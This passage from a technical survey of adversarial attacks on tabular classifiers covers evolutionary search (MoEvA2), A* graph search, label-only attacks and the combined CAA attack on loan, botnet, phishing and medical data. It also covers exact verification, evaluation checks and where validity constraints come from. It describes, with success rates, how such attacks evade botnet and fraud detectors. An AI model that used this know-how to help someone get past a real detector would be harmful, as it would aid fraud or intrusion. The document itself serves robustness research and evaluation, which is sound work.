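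1. Crossover builds new candidates by exchanging a stretch of columns between two parents. A relation still holds if all its features come from the same valid parent, but it can break if they do not. For example, parents with amounts and instalments of (10,000, 332.14) and (10,500, 348.75) can produce the impossible loan (10,500, 332.14).
2. Mutation randomly changes some features of the new candidates. It respects constraints on single features, so it leaves immutable features alone and stays within the boundaries, but it does not enforce relations.
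3. Selection decides which candidates survive, using Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

Suppose the population contains these four candidates.

| Candidate | Score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

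A and B both dominate C, and no candidate dominates the other three. MoEvA2 first keeps the candidates that nothing dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on until the population is full. If the last group does not fit, it picks members that represent different trade-offs. B is invalid but can survive because it has the lowest score, and a later generation may remove its violation.

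C-PGD would need a weight to decide between A and B, whereas MoEvA2 can keep both. The units of the penalties still matter because the third number is their sum.

Crossover and mutation don't reliably produce values that satisfy an equation, so many successful adversarial loans probably keep the original amount, rate, term and instalment and change other features.

On neural networks, MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loans (LCLD) and all the botnet records (CTU-13). The botnet records needed many more generations. Their success rate was only 12.92% after 100 generations, but it reached 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. On the loans, it was already 95.45% after 50.

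Simonetto and colleagues also attacked random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. A forest's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The table includes a fourth dataset, Malware, with 24,222 features of Windows programs. The last column gives the success rate of an older forest attack that ignores the constraints.

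| Dataset | Found a valid candidate | Found a mislabelled one | Found one that is both | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Malware | 100% | 100% | 39.30% | 0% |
| URL | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% | 8.50% |

MoEvA2 failed for different reasons on CTU-13 and Malware. On CTU-13 it rarely fooled the forest at all, while on Malware it fooled the forest every time but usually had to break a constraint to do so. The forest's flat score may explain part of the gap between forests and neural networks, because a mutation that crosses no threshold leaves the score unchanged and gives the search no sign of progress.

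On the loan data, retraining on adversarial examples from MoEvA2 protected the random forest far better than the neural network. The attack's success rate fell from 41.51% to 3.90% on the forest but stayed at 85.20% on the network. On the botnet data, the network benefited more from retraining, with the success rate falling from 100% to 0.8%, compared with a drop from 5.41% to 4.67% on the forest.

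### Graph search and its guarantee

When MoEvA2 finds an attack, a smaller one may still exist. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that can rule this out under certain conditions. The search represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a record the attacker could produce, and each edge is an allowed change with a cost. An attack is a path from the original record to a misclassified one, and its cost is the sum of its edge costs.

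The search keeps a queue of records it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes out the most promising one and stops if the classifier mislabels it. Otherwise it adds that record's neighbours to the queue. This general scheme is called BF*, for best-first search.

Whether BF* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost attack depends on how it ranks the queue. The A* variant ranks each record by the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first mislabelled record A* takes from the queue has the lowest possible cost, because any attack through another queued record would cost at least as much.

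For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives such an estimate. Suppose an account's bot score is 1.2 above the decision boundary, the largest weight on any feature is 0.5, and the attacker wants to minimise the total change across features. Changing a feature by 1 lowers the score by at most 0.5, so the total change must be at least 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. Features change only in whole steps, so the true minimum is at least 3, and 2.4 is a safe underestimate.

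The result is optimal only within the graph, so a lower-cost attack may exist if the attacker has an option that the graph lacks. Optimality also requires the queue to keep every candidate and the search to run until it finds a mislabelled record or exhausts the graph. With 11 features of 20 levels each, the graph has about 205 trillion nodes, so meeting these requirements may be impossible. For neural networks, a safe estimate of the remaining cost requires computationally intensive verification methods.

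The guarantee also does not carry over directly to an L_2 budget, because the lowest-cost path need not lead to the nearest record in L_2 distance. For example, two steps of length 1 in different features have a path cost of 2 but produce a record only 1.41 away from the original.

Kulynych and colleagues tested A* on 41 Twitter accounts that a logistic regression had flagged as bots. Each change either moved a numerical feature to an adjacent bucket, out of 20, or switched whether the account used a given posting app. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade the detector. The shortest path to evasion was up to 26 times as long as the distance to the decision boundary calculated with continuous features, so ignoring the discrete steps made the detector look much easier to evade than it was.

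Multiplying the estimate in A* by a factor above 1 can speed up the search, but it weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 5, the cost is at most five times the minimum. In the experiment, this factor cut the running time by three orders of magnitude, and every attack that only had to flip the label still had the minimum cost.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give up the guarantee entirely. Their attack keeps only one record in the queue and always makes the change that most raises the wrong class's score per unit of cost. On the two datasets they tried, keeping 10 or 100 records gave the same success rates to the nearest percentage point. In one dataset, of card transactions, the attacker could change only three features, so a wider search had little to add. They also restrict continuous features to a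 grid, which speeds up the search but can miss attacks between the grid points.

Relations between features are a bigger problem for this method. If every node must be valid and every edge changes one feature, a loan has no neighbour with a different amount, because the instalment must change too. Kireev and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving out features that depend on each other. The 2018 framework could use an edge that changes both the amount and the instalment, but someone has to define such edges for each dataset.

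### Attacks that see only the label

MoEvA2 and these graph searches use the classifier's score, but a rejected applicant usually learns only the decision. Decision-based attacks are designed for this case. They typically find a misclassified record, however distant from the original, and then move it closer while keeping it misclassified.

In 2025, Kazoom and colleagues adapted this approach to records. Their attack tries larger and larger random changes until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the segment between the last correctly labelled record and the first mislabelled one. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value. The attack keeps values within their ranges, rounds features that must be whole numbers and uses only existing categories.

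Halving the segment between two inputs works badly if the valid set has gaps. If a lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, the midpoint has a term of 48 months, and the lender's system would reject it without giving a decision. Changing the term to 36 or 60 months avoids this, but the attacker must then recompute the instalment.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates between 95% and 100% for eight models on five datasets, always within ten iterations. But their main results give no distances, and some of the successes are doubtful. One dataset describes a balance scale, where the weights and their distances from the centre determine the correct label. Changing these numbers can change that label, so a model that changes its prediction may be right. Another dataset contains finished games of noughts and crosses. Replacing one X with an O leaves a valid category in every square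 but always gives an impossible board, because the counts of the two marks no longer fit a game in which X moves first.

Silva and colleagues tested two decision-based attacks from image research, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump, on 1,000 network flows classified by CatBoost, a tree ensemble. One version of each attack ignored validity. The other rounded integer features and restored the one-hot groups, but only after the attack had finished. The table also shows A2PM, a method for records that draws its changes from patterns in the data. The weighted column discounts distant or invalid results.

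| Attack | Validity step | Changed predictions | Weighted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 |
| HopSkipJump | at the end | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 |
| BoundaryAttack | none | 68.8% | 0.1% | 420 |
| BoundaryAttack | at the end | 9.4% | 9.4% | 422 |
| A2PM | built in | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 |

Without the validity step, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain 0 or 1. Correcting the records at the end undid many attacks, much as calling a solver after PGD did. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at every step instead. A2PM changed more predictions than either and was over a thousand times faster, so on this data realistic proposals mattered more than careful exploration of the decision boundary. The test covered only four features and no relations between them.

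ZOO, another attack in the same test, estimates a gradient by measuring how tiny changes to the input affect the score. It changed no predictions, probably because CatBoost's score, like a forest's, does not respond to tiny changes. Working without access to gradients does not help much if the attack still relies on estimating one.

### CAA: gradient first, search second

Gradient attacks are fast and search attacks can succeed where gradients fail, so Simonetto and colleagues combined the two in 2024. Their Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) sets aside records the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD, the gradient attack with repair and adaptive steps, on the rest. It then runs MoEvA2 only on the records for which CAPGD found no valid altered version within the budget that the model misclassifies.

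The two parts need very different amounts of computation. CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, while MoEvA2 runs for 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, or about 10,000 evaluations per record.

Simonetto and colleagues chose CAPGD and MoEvA2 by comparing which records each of three attacks could break. CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where MoEvA2 and BF* both failed, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 where the other two failed. BF* succeeded on only five that the other two missed, so they left it out.

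The evaluation of CAA used the four recurring datasets, five neural network architectures and an L_2 budget of 0.5. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network weight its inputs differently for each record. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first trains on filling in hidden values. The table gives robust accuracy for half of the 20 dataset-architecture combinations, along with running times in seconds.

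| Dataset, model | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MoEvA2 | CAA | MoEvA2 time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 93.2% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 | 17 |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 93.2% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 90 | 73 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 38.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 | 10 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 52.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 | 13 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 | 57 |
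| CTU-13, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98 | 110 |
| CTU-13, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 | 116 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 | 182 |
| WiDS, RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 77.0% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 52 | 49 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 | 25 |

CAA had the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations, largely because it succeeds whenever either of its parts does. The exception was STG on LCLD, where BF* lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.6 points but took more than three times as long. CAA's practical advantage is speed. It was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 where CAPGD succeeded on most records, but slightly slower on CTU-13, where CAPGD never succeeded.

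CAPGD alone left lower robust accuracy than MoEvA2 in ten combinations, including all five on WiDS. MoEvA2 did better in eight and the two tied in the other two, so search was not generally the stronger of the two. With 186 features, 10,000 candidates cover very little of the space, and a gradient helps identify which features to change.

On CTU-13 with TabNet, CAPGD left accuracy unchanged at 96.1%, while MoEvA2 reduced it to 0%. An evaluator who had tried only gradient attacks would have reported that the model was completely robust. BF* also reduced accuracy, to 13.0%, even though this version changes one feature at a time and does not support relations, so many of the valid attacks may have been fairly simple. CAPGD can change hundreds of features in one step, which gives it many chances to break one of the 360 relations, whereas a search can change a few features and leave the rest alone.

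BF* did poorly elsewhere, but this is weak evidence about graph search in general. Simonetto and colleagues divided each numerical feature into 150 bins and stopped the search after 100 iterations, so the optimality guarantee did not apply. Even with these limits, BF* took almost three hours against TabNet on WiDS, compared with 25 seconds for CAA.

Researchers have since used CAA to test other kinds of model. In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applied it to TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two foundation models that are pretrained on synthetic tables and learn from supplied examples at prediction time. The study used the same budget of 0.5 but left out CTU-13, which has more features than the models accept. The table shows accuracy on the critical class before and after CAA.

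| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |

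The foundation models were far less robust than STG but more robust than TabNet. In some cases, search accounted for much of the attack's effect. On phishing addresses, CAPGD alone left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy, and adding MoEvA2 lowered this to 20.2%. CAPGD cannot run on the tree ensembles, random forest and XGBoost, so their results come from MoEvA2 alone.

The study also tested whether records made to fool one model fool another. Validity carries over because Ω does not depend on the classifier. Loans that CAA had altered to fool VIME left TabPFNv2 at 9.9% and TabICL at 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks on those models. Loans altered to fool TabPFNv2 were much less effective against VIME, leaving it at 47.5%. An attacker without access to the target model may therefore do well with a substitute, but the result depends heavily on the choice of substitute.

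## What it shows when an attack finds nothing

When an attack fails on a record, that record counts towards robust accuracy, whatever the reason for the failure. The model may label every record in the feasible set correctly. The set may contain almost nothing besides the original record, in which case any model would pass. Or the set may contain an adversarial example that the optimiser missed. Only the first reason shows that the model is robust, and the attack's output looks the same in all three cases.

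### Listing every valid change

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) separated these cases on credit data in *Prediction without Preclusion*, though to help applicants rather than to test attacks. They asked whether a refused applicant has recourse, meaning a valid change to the record that would get the loan approved. Finding such a change is mathematically an evasion attack without a size limit.

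The smallest example has two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are at least 60. Both can change only from no to yes. An applicant at (0, 0) can reach all four combinations, but one at (1, 1) can only stay there. An attack on the second applicant fails against every model, so its failure is not evidence that a model is robust.

For larger problems, a mixed-integer solver lists every record that an applicant can reach. The solver finds the smallest valid change, the program forbids that exact change, and the solver looks for the next one until none is left. The program then runs the model on the whole list. If every record gets the same label, no valid change can alter the prediction. The list does not depend on the model, so testing a second model only requires new predictions. The method needs discrete features and a list short enough to finish. With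 an incomplete list, the method can still find a change that alters the prediction, but it cannot prove that none exists.

They tested XGBoost on 5,842 credit records from the scoring company FICO. Of the applicants whom the model refused, 22.3% had no valid change that would get them approved. DiCE, a search tool that suggests such changes, returned nothing for 42.7% of refused applicants. About half of these (21.1% of all refused applicants) did have a valid change. For another 42.1%, DiCE suggested a change that broke a constraint. It found a valid change for only 15.2%, although 77.7% had one. If invalid outputs were counted as failures, 84.8% of refused applicants would seem to have no valid change, when the true figure is 22.3%. DiCE enforces only some rules on single features, so an attack designed to handle relations between features should miss fewer valid changes.

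### Larger budgets and longer searches

When a complete list isn't feasible, an evaluator can vary the attack and see how the result changes. Simonetto and colleagues did this in 2024 for CAA, their combination of CAPGD and MoEvA2.

On LCLD, STG's measured robust accuracy rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5, which already showed that the optimiser had missed attacks. TabTransformer's also rose, from 2.2% to 7.1%.

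A longer search can also succeed less often. At ε = 0.5, TabTransformer's robust accuracy on LCLD was 7.9% with 100 generations of MoEvA2 and 10.5% with 1,000. This may be because MoEvA2, as Simonetto and colleagues described it in 2021, returns only its last population, so it can lose a successful candidate it found earlier.

On CTU-13 the two sweeps give very different impressions. The table shows robust accuracy.

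| Model | ε = 0.5, 100 generations | ε = 5, 100 generations | ε = 0.5, 200 generations | ε = 0.5, 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.0% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 40.8% | 34.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 86.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Raising the perturbation budget tenfold, to ε = 5, did not change RLN's accuracy, but running ten times as many generations at the original budget reduced it to zero. The attacks found by the longer search also lie inside the larger ball, so the short search at ε = 5 missed attacks on about 94% of the botnet records. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues had already raised the number of generations on CTU-13 from 100 to 1,000 because the score was falling too slowly, but the 2024 comparison went back to 100.

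The result for TabTransformer is less clear. Valid attacks exist for at least 8.8% of the records at ε = 5, but even the long search found almost none at ε = 0.5. The nearest attacks may lie outside the ε = 0.5 ball, or the search may need to be even longer.

No attack on STG succeeded in any test, which could mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were too weak. An attack on an image classifier that fails with an unlimited budget must be faulty, because the attacker could swap in a picture of another class. On CTU-13, even an unlimited attack could fail without being faulty, because 324 features are immutable and connections can only increase, so the attacker may be unable to reach any harmless record. The budget of ε = 5 was also limited, since 432 mutable features between 0 and 1 allow a distance of up to 20.8. Another check is to inspect the gates that STG learns, which shut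 off features. If the gates of all 432 mutable features are closed, the attacker cannot change the score, and the model is robust to this attacker at any budget. If some are open, it remains undecided whether the model is robust or the attacks were too weak.

A flat curve is therefore weak evidence by itself. On LCLD, STG's robust accuracy stayed between 53.5% and 53.7% as the search grew from 50 to 1,000 generations, but a different attack, the graph search BF*, lowered it to 53.0%.

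Gradient attacks also stop too early. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's methods on images well past their default limits and recorded when each found its best point. This varied from image to image and often happened after the default limit. Their solver, PyGRANSO, reports how close it is to a stationary point, where no small move improves the objective, and how badly the constraints are violated. An evaluator can use these numbers to tell an interrupted run from a converged one, but a converged run may still have missed a better point elsewhere.

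### A defence that rules out no valid record

As a defence, Simonetto and colleagues retrained their 2021 models with the engineered features described earlier. Each is a binary feature that records whether exactly one of two existing features has reached its average. Every attacked record had to keep these features consistent. Against neural networks, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on LCLD and from 100% to 0% on CTU-13.

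The new constraints exclude none of the attacks, because every valid record x has exactly one valid extension, (x, e(x)), which anyone can compute. The defended classifier h′(x, e(x)) is therefore just another classifier of the original features. The fall in attack success must come from the retrained model, from the way the norm treats the new features, or from a harder search.

The norm could matter a great deal. Simonetto and colleagues pair the most important mutable features and keep the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of columns. If they use every pair among the chosen features, this gives five features and ten pairs on LCLD, and 19 features and 171 pairs on CTU-13. When one of the 19 crosses its average, all 18 pairs that contain it flip. If the norm counts the new features, this alone costs √18 ≈ 4.24, and the whole budget was 4. On LCLD, one crossing flips four pairs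 and costs 2, with a budget of 0.2. (If k of n paired features cross, k(n − k) pairs flip, so the only free crossing is to move all of them at once.)

Under that norm, no attacker could move any paired feature across its average on either dataset. This could explain the entire fall on CTU-13, in which case the fall would be an artefact of the norm. The detector computes the engineered features from the others, so a botnet operator does not submit them and flipping them takes no effort.

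The LCLD results suggest that the norm or the search played a part there too. With the defence, MoEvA2 still found at least one mislabelled candidate for 93.33% of the loans, down from 99.90%, but the share with a fully successful candidate fell by 17 points. The share of loans for which all the mislabelled candidates were invalid or over budget rose from 2.4% to 12.9%. This is not conclusive, because an invalid candidate can fool the defended model by flipping an engineered feature on its own.

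For random forests, the defence cut MoEvA2's success rate on LCLD from 41.51% to 19.73%, but on CTU-13 the rate rose from 5.41% to 6.63%. The increase amounts to about five records, so it may be chance.

Three attacks on the same retrained network would separate the explanations:

1. Compute the engineered features automatically from each candidate, and measure the norm on the original features only. Any fall that remains comes from the retrained model, or from a search that finds this model harder for reasons unrelated to the constraints.
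2. Compute them automatically, but include them in the norm. The additional fall is the norm's effect.
3. Leave them for the search to set, but exclude them from the norm. The additional fall comes from the harder search.

Researchers should also retrain the undefended network from several random starts to see how much attack success varies without any defence. With less compute and no new search, they can compute the engineered features of the attacks that succeeded on the undefended network and run the defended network on them. Any that still succeed are valid attacks on the defended network, even if MoEvA2's search on that network missed them.

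### What exact methods can settle

When an attack finds no adversarial example, an exact verifier can prove that none exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls such methods sound and complete, meaning that they never certify a false property and, given enough time, return either a counterexample or a proof. This can take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

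One approach writes the network as a mixed-integer program. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the verifier MIPVerify does this for an L_∞ ball. Each input becomes a variable, the ball becomes a lower and an upper limit on each input, and the weighted sums in each layer become linear equations. A ReLU unit y = max(0, t) also needs a binary variable a. If t lies between −2 and 3, a standard encoding is

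y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ t + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = t, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then looks for an input that the model misclassifies. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) notes that the approach also works for tree ensembles, where gradients are no use.

Validity constraints fit into the same program. Each linear relation adds a row. Counts and one-hot groups become integer variables, and each "or" needs a binary variable to select a branch. Even the instalment formula fits if the lender fixes the rate, because the formula is then linear within the branch for each loan term. If the rate could change too, the program would need non-linear constraints, which are much harder to solve exactly. An L_2 budget adds one quadratic constraint.

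SMT solvers such as Z3 are an alternative. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, used another, Marabou, on network traffic. They specify a region, such as all flows with a well-formed handshake and ordinary packet sizes and timings, instead of a ball around each record. They then prove that the detector gives every flow in the region the same label.

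Disjunctions were the main obstacle to verification. Allowing each of ten packets to travel in either direction requires 2^10 = 1,024 checks. They kept only four combinations of directions, which covered about 60% of the malicious training traffic and cut the number of checks to 16. They also avoided features that depend heavily on others, such as mean packet size, and CTU-13 consists largely of such aggregate features. Verification time also grew faster than network size. One specification took 41 seconds to verify for a network with 43,776 parameters and almost five and a half hours for one with 2.84 million, which is 480 times as long for 65 times the parameters.

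The networks of 2021 were small by these standards. Their layer sizes imply about 5,700 parameters for the loan network and 55,000 for the botnet network. If they use ReLU units, an exact answer for the loan network looks feasible. The botnet network could take far longer because it has many more inputs and 360 relations, but a proof there would show whether the defence that reduced MoEvA2's success to zero works.

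For larger networks, verifiers rely on bounds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. Otherwise it computes bounds on the outputs over an input region and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases. These verifiers often take boxes as input regions. A box gives each feature its own range, so it can hold immutable features fixed but cannot express a relation such as open_accounts ≤ total_accounts. An equation can be handled by adding a first layer that computes, for example, the instalment from the amount, so that the box covers only the features the attacker chooses freely.

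With linear classifiers, a proof can cover untested records. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search for boxes of feature values in which no valid action can change the prediction. Their proofs use Farkas' lemma, which says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them gives a contradiction. For example, adding x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 gives 0 ≤ −1. The method handles both continuous and discrete features and takes seconds on their datasets. If a fraud detector flags every record in such a box as fraud, no valid action can make any of them evade detection.

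### Certificates for the whole ball

Many certificates cover the full L_p ball and ignore the constraints Ω. They remain valid under the constraints because if no perturbation in the ball changes the label, none in Δ_p(x) does. But a perturbation in the ball may change the label even when none in Δ_p(x) does, and the gap between robustness on the two sets can be very large.

The earlier record (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) has the constraint f_3 = f_1 + f_2 and an L_2 budget of 0.1. Its score, 3·f_1 − f_3, starts at 0.2, and we assume the model makes a mistake when the score exceeds 0.45. The score can reach 0.2 + 0.1·√10 ≈ 0.52 within the ball, so the model can't be certified over the whole ball. Among the valid records in the ball, the score reaches only about 0.42, so no valid attack exists.

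Adding 10·(f_1 + f_2 − f_3) to the score changes nothing for the attacker, because the term is zero for every valid record, but over the whole ball the score can then reach 2.17. Increasing the multiplier would widen the gap without limit. A trained network could easily contain such a term, because its training data consists of valid records and so does not determine how it scores invalid ones.

In 2021 plain PGD fooled the botnet-detection network on every record, but none of the adversarial examples it produced were valid. A certificate for the whole ball would therefore have failed on every record. That failure would not have been misleading, because MoEvA2 found valid attacks on every record too. But the certificate would also fail for a network that only impossible traffic could fool.

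Smoothing methods can have a related problem. They add random noise to an input many times and derive a certified radius from the predictions. Flood and colleagues tried one called BARS on their detector. Its noise pushed most features below zero, and after the features were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the predictions did not change. The radii were larger than 1 and gave little information about real traffic.

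A verifier can search a set between the ball and the exact set by enforcing the constraints it can encode and dropping the rest. Any proof still holds, because this set contains the exact set, but a counterexample must pass the full validity check before it counts as an attack. Freezing the immutable features is the easiest first step.

Bounds can also be too loose to certify a record that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) explains that incomplete methods stay sound by overestimating the range of possible outputs.

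### Checks an evaluator can run

The most direct test of an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep all of a network except its last layer. For each input, they draw some points well inside the ball and others on its edge, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is a known adversarial example, and an attack that finds none is too weak. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

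Under validity constraints, the planted points must be valid. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Zimmermann and colleagues redraw each edge point until the detector accepts it. That would be slow for loans, where only about one in 3,300 random pairs of amount and instalment is valid. A better method is to draw the free features at random, compute the dependent ones and keep the points that fit the budget. A planted test on STG would show whether its 95.3% on CTU-13 is meaningful. If 1,000 generations of MoEvA2 cannot find a planted valid attack, the failure to find a natural one is not evidence of robustness.

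Several other checks need little extra work:

- Sample valid changes before attacking. If a record has almost none within the budget, report it separately, because any model would pass on it.
- Try random valid changes as an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends at least 10,000 random perturbations per example. If they succeed more often than the real attack, the attack is faulty.
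- Count a record as broken if any attack breaks it, with any random start, at any generation and at any smaller budget.
- Increase the budget and the length of the search separately, and spend the extra search on the records that survived.
- Run the same attack on a similar undefended model, where it should succeed.
- For gradient attacks, look for problems in the optimisation itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes six types of failure and automatic tests for them.

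A verifier can then check the records on which every attack failed. Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 records correctly before any attack, attacks succeed on 400, the verifier proves 350 safe, and 250 stay undecided. Exact robust accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%. Reporting only the 60% would count every undecided record as safe.

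## Where the constraints come from and whether they are right

Even an exact verifier's result holds only for the Ω it receives. If Ω lacks a rule, the verifier may return a loan that no lender could issue. It may also certify a model that a real loan would evade, because Ω contains a rule that real loans break.

### Sound and complete constraint sets

A constraint set Ω is sound if every record that satisfies it could exist, and complete if every record that could exist satisfies it. For formulas that mention the original record, "could exist" means that this attacker could produce the record. An Ω with a missing rule is unsound, not incomplete. An empty Ω is complete because it rejects nothing, and an unsatisfiable Ω is trivially sound.

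Without the instalment formula, Ω accepts a loan of 10,500 with instalments of 332.14. An attack that produces this loan counts as a success, which overstates the threat. Suppose instead that Ω contains the formula but also the false rule T = 36, because whoever wrote it had seen only three-year loans. Ω then rejects the 60-month loan of 10,000 with its correct instalment of 222.44. If the classifier gets that loan wrong, a real attack exists and the evaluation misses it. A true rule with too small a tolerance for rounding also rejects valid loans, so the evaluation can miss attacks in the same way.

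An evaluator can bound a model's true robust accuracy by using two versions of Ω, one sound and one complete. Attacks that succeed under the sound set are real threats even if that set is incomplete, so they give an upper bound. Proofs that no attack exists under the complete set hold for every real record even if that set is unsound, so they give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies all the test records correctly, attacks under the sound set break 30% of them, and a verifier proves 45% safe under the complete set. True robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 70%.

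By skipping the validity check, Nassiri and colleagues in effect used an empty Ω, which is complete but far from sound.

### Five sources of constraints

Each common source of constraints tends to miss some rules and to invent others.

| Source | Rules it tends to miss | Real records it tends to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | those nobody wrote down | exceptions to rules of thumb |
| Ranges in training data | all relations between features | values beyond those seen so far |
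| Valiant's algorithm | arithmetic, and any rule that one faulty record breaks | combinations absent from the data |
| Soft denial constraints | arithmetic, except in steps | rare but genuine records |
| Null-space relations | non-linear rules and inequalities | records from unusual conditions |

Experts can write exact formulas, such as the one for the instalment, but experts are not always available. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) note that dataset documentation often leaves out the constraints and that few people have the expertise to reconstruct them. The constraints used in published attacks are also hard to check. In the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 21 of 61 attacks have public code, and without the code it can be impossible to tell which formulas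 an attack enforced.

Hand-written rules can be false too. For data on bank customers, Ben-Tov and colleagues took four "golden" constraints, which they treat as ground truth, from earlier work by Deutch and Frost. One is that students are single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the records, so a few real students break it. Another is that administrators have a secondary education. Every record satisfies it, but an administrator could have a degree.

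Ranges are the easiest constraints to learn, and their error rate has a simple bound. If the next record comes from the same source as N training records, each of the N + 1 records is equally likely to hold the largest value of a feature. The chance that the new value exceeds all the old ones is therefore at most 1/(N + 1), and the same bound applies to the chance that it falls below them all. With d features, the ranges reject a genuine new record with probability at most 2d/(N + 1). For the 186 features and 91,713 records of WiDS, this bound is 0.4%. If the ranges are learned only from the records of patients who died, it rises to 4.7%.

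This bound does not apply to an attacker, who doesn't draw records at random. If the highest income in the training data is 10 million, the learned range excludes an application with an income of 11 million, although anyone can enter that number.

### Valiant's algorithm

Leslie Valiant's algorithm, which Sheatsley and colleagues used in 2021, learns Boolean clauses by elimination. It starts with every possible clause and deletes any that a training record violates.

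Suppose a credit file records whether a borrower has any account (b) and whether any account is open (a). The four possible clauses are a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ ¬b. A borrower with no accounts eliminates a ∨ b, one whose accounts are all closed eliminates a ∨ ¬b, and one with an open account eliminates ¬a ∨ ¬b. The remaining clause, ¬a ∨ b, correctly rules out having an open account without having an account. If the data contained no borrower whose accounts are all closed, a ∨ ¬b would also survive, and Ω would wrongly require everyone with an account to have an open one.

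With clean data, the algorithm never deletes a true clause, and it keeps a false one until it finds a counterexample. The number of false clauses that survive depends on the starting set. If a clause may list all but one value of each feature, it can exclude a single combination, such as "60 months and car". Starting from all such clauses, the algorithm ends with a set that accepts only the training records. This set is sound but useless for testing, because an attack could only return a training record.

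Sheatsley and colleagues went to the other extreme and allowed only one value per feature in each clause. They prove that the resulting constraints accept the most records. This choice also keeps the computation manageable, since ten features with four values each give about a million such clauses, compared with about 289 billion if a clause may allow one to three values per feature.

Some of the clauses learned from network traffic are rules that a specialist would recognise, such as that a connection the receiver rejected carries no bytes. Another is that failed connections to a given service are spread over many destinations, a pattern that in this dataset came almost exclusively from probing attacks. This rule reflects the habits of the recorded attackers, and other traffic could violate it.

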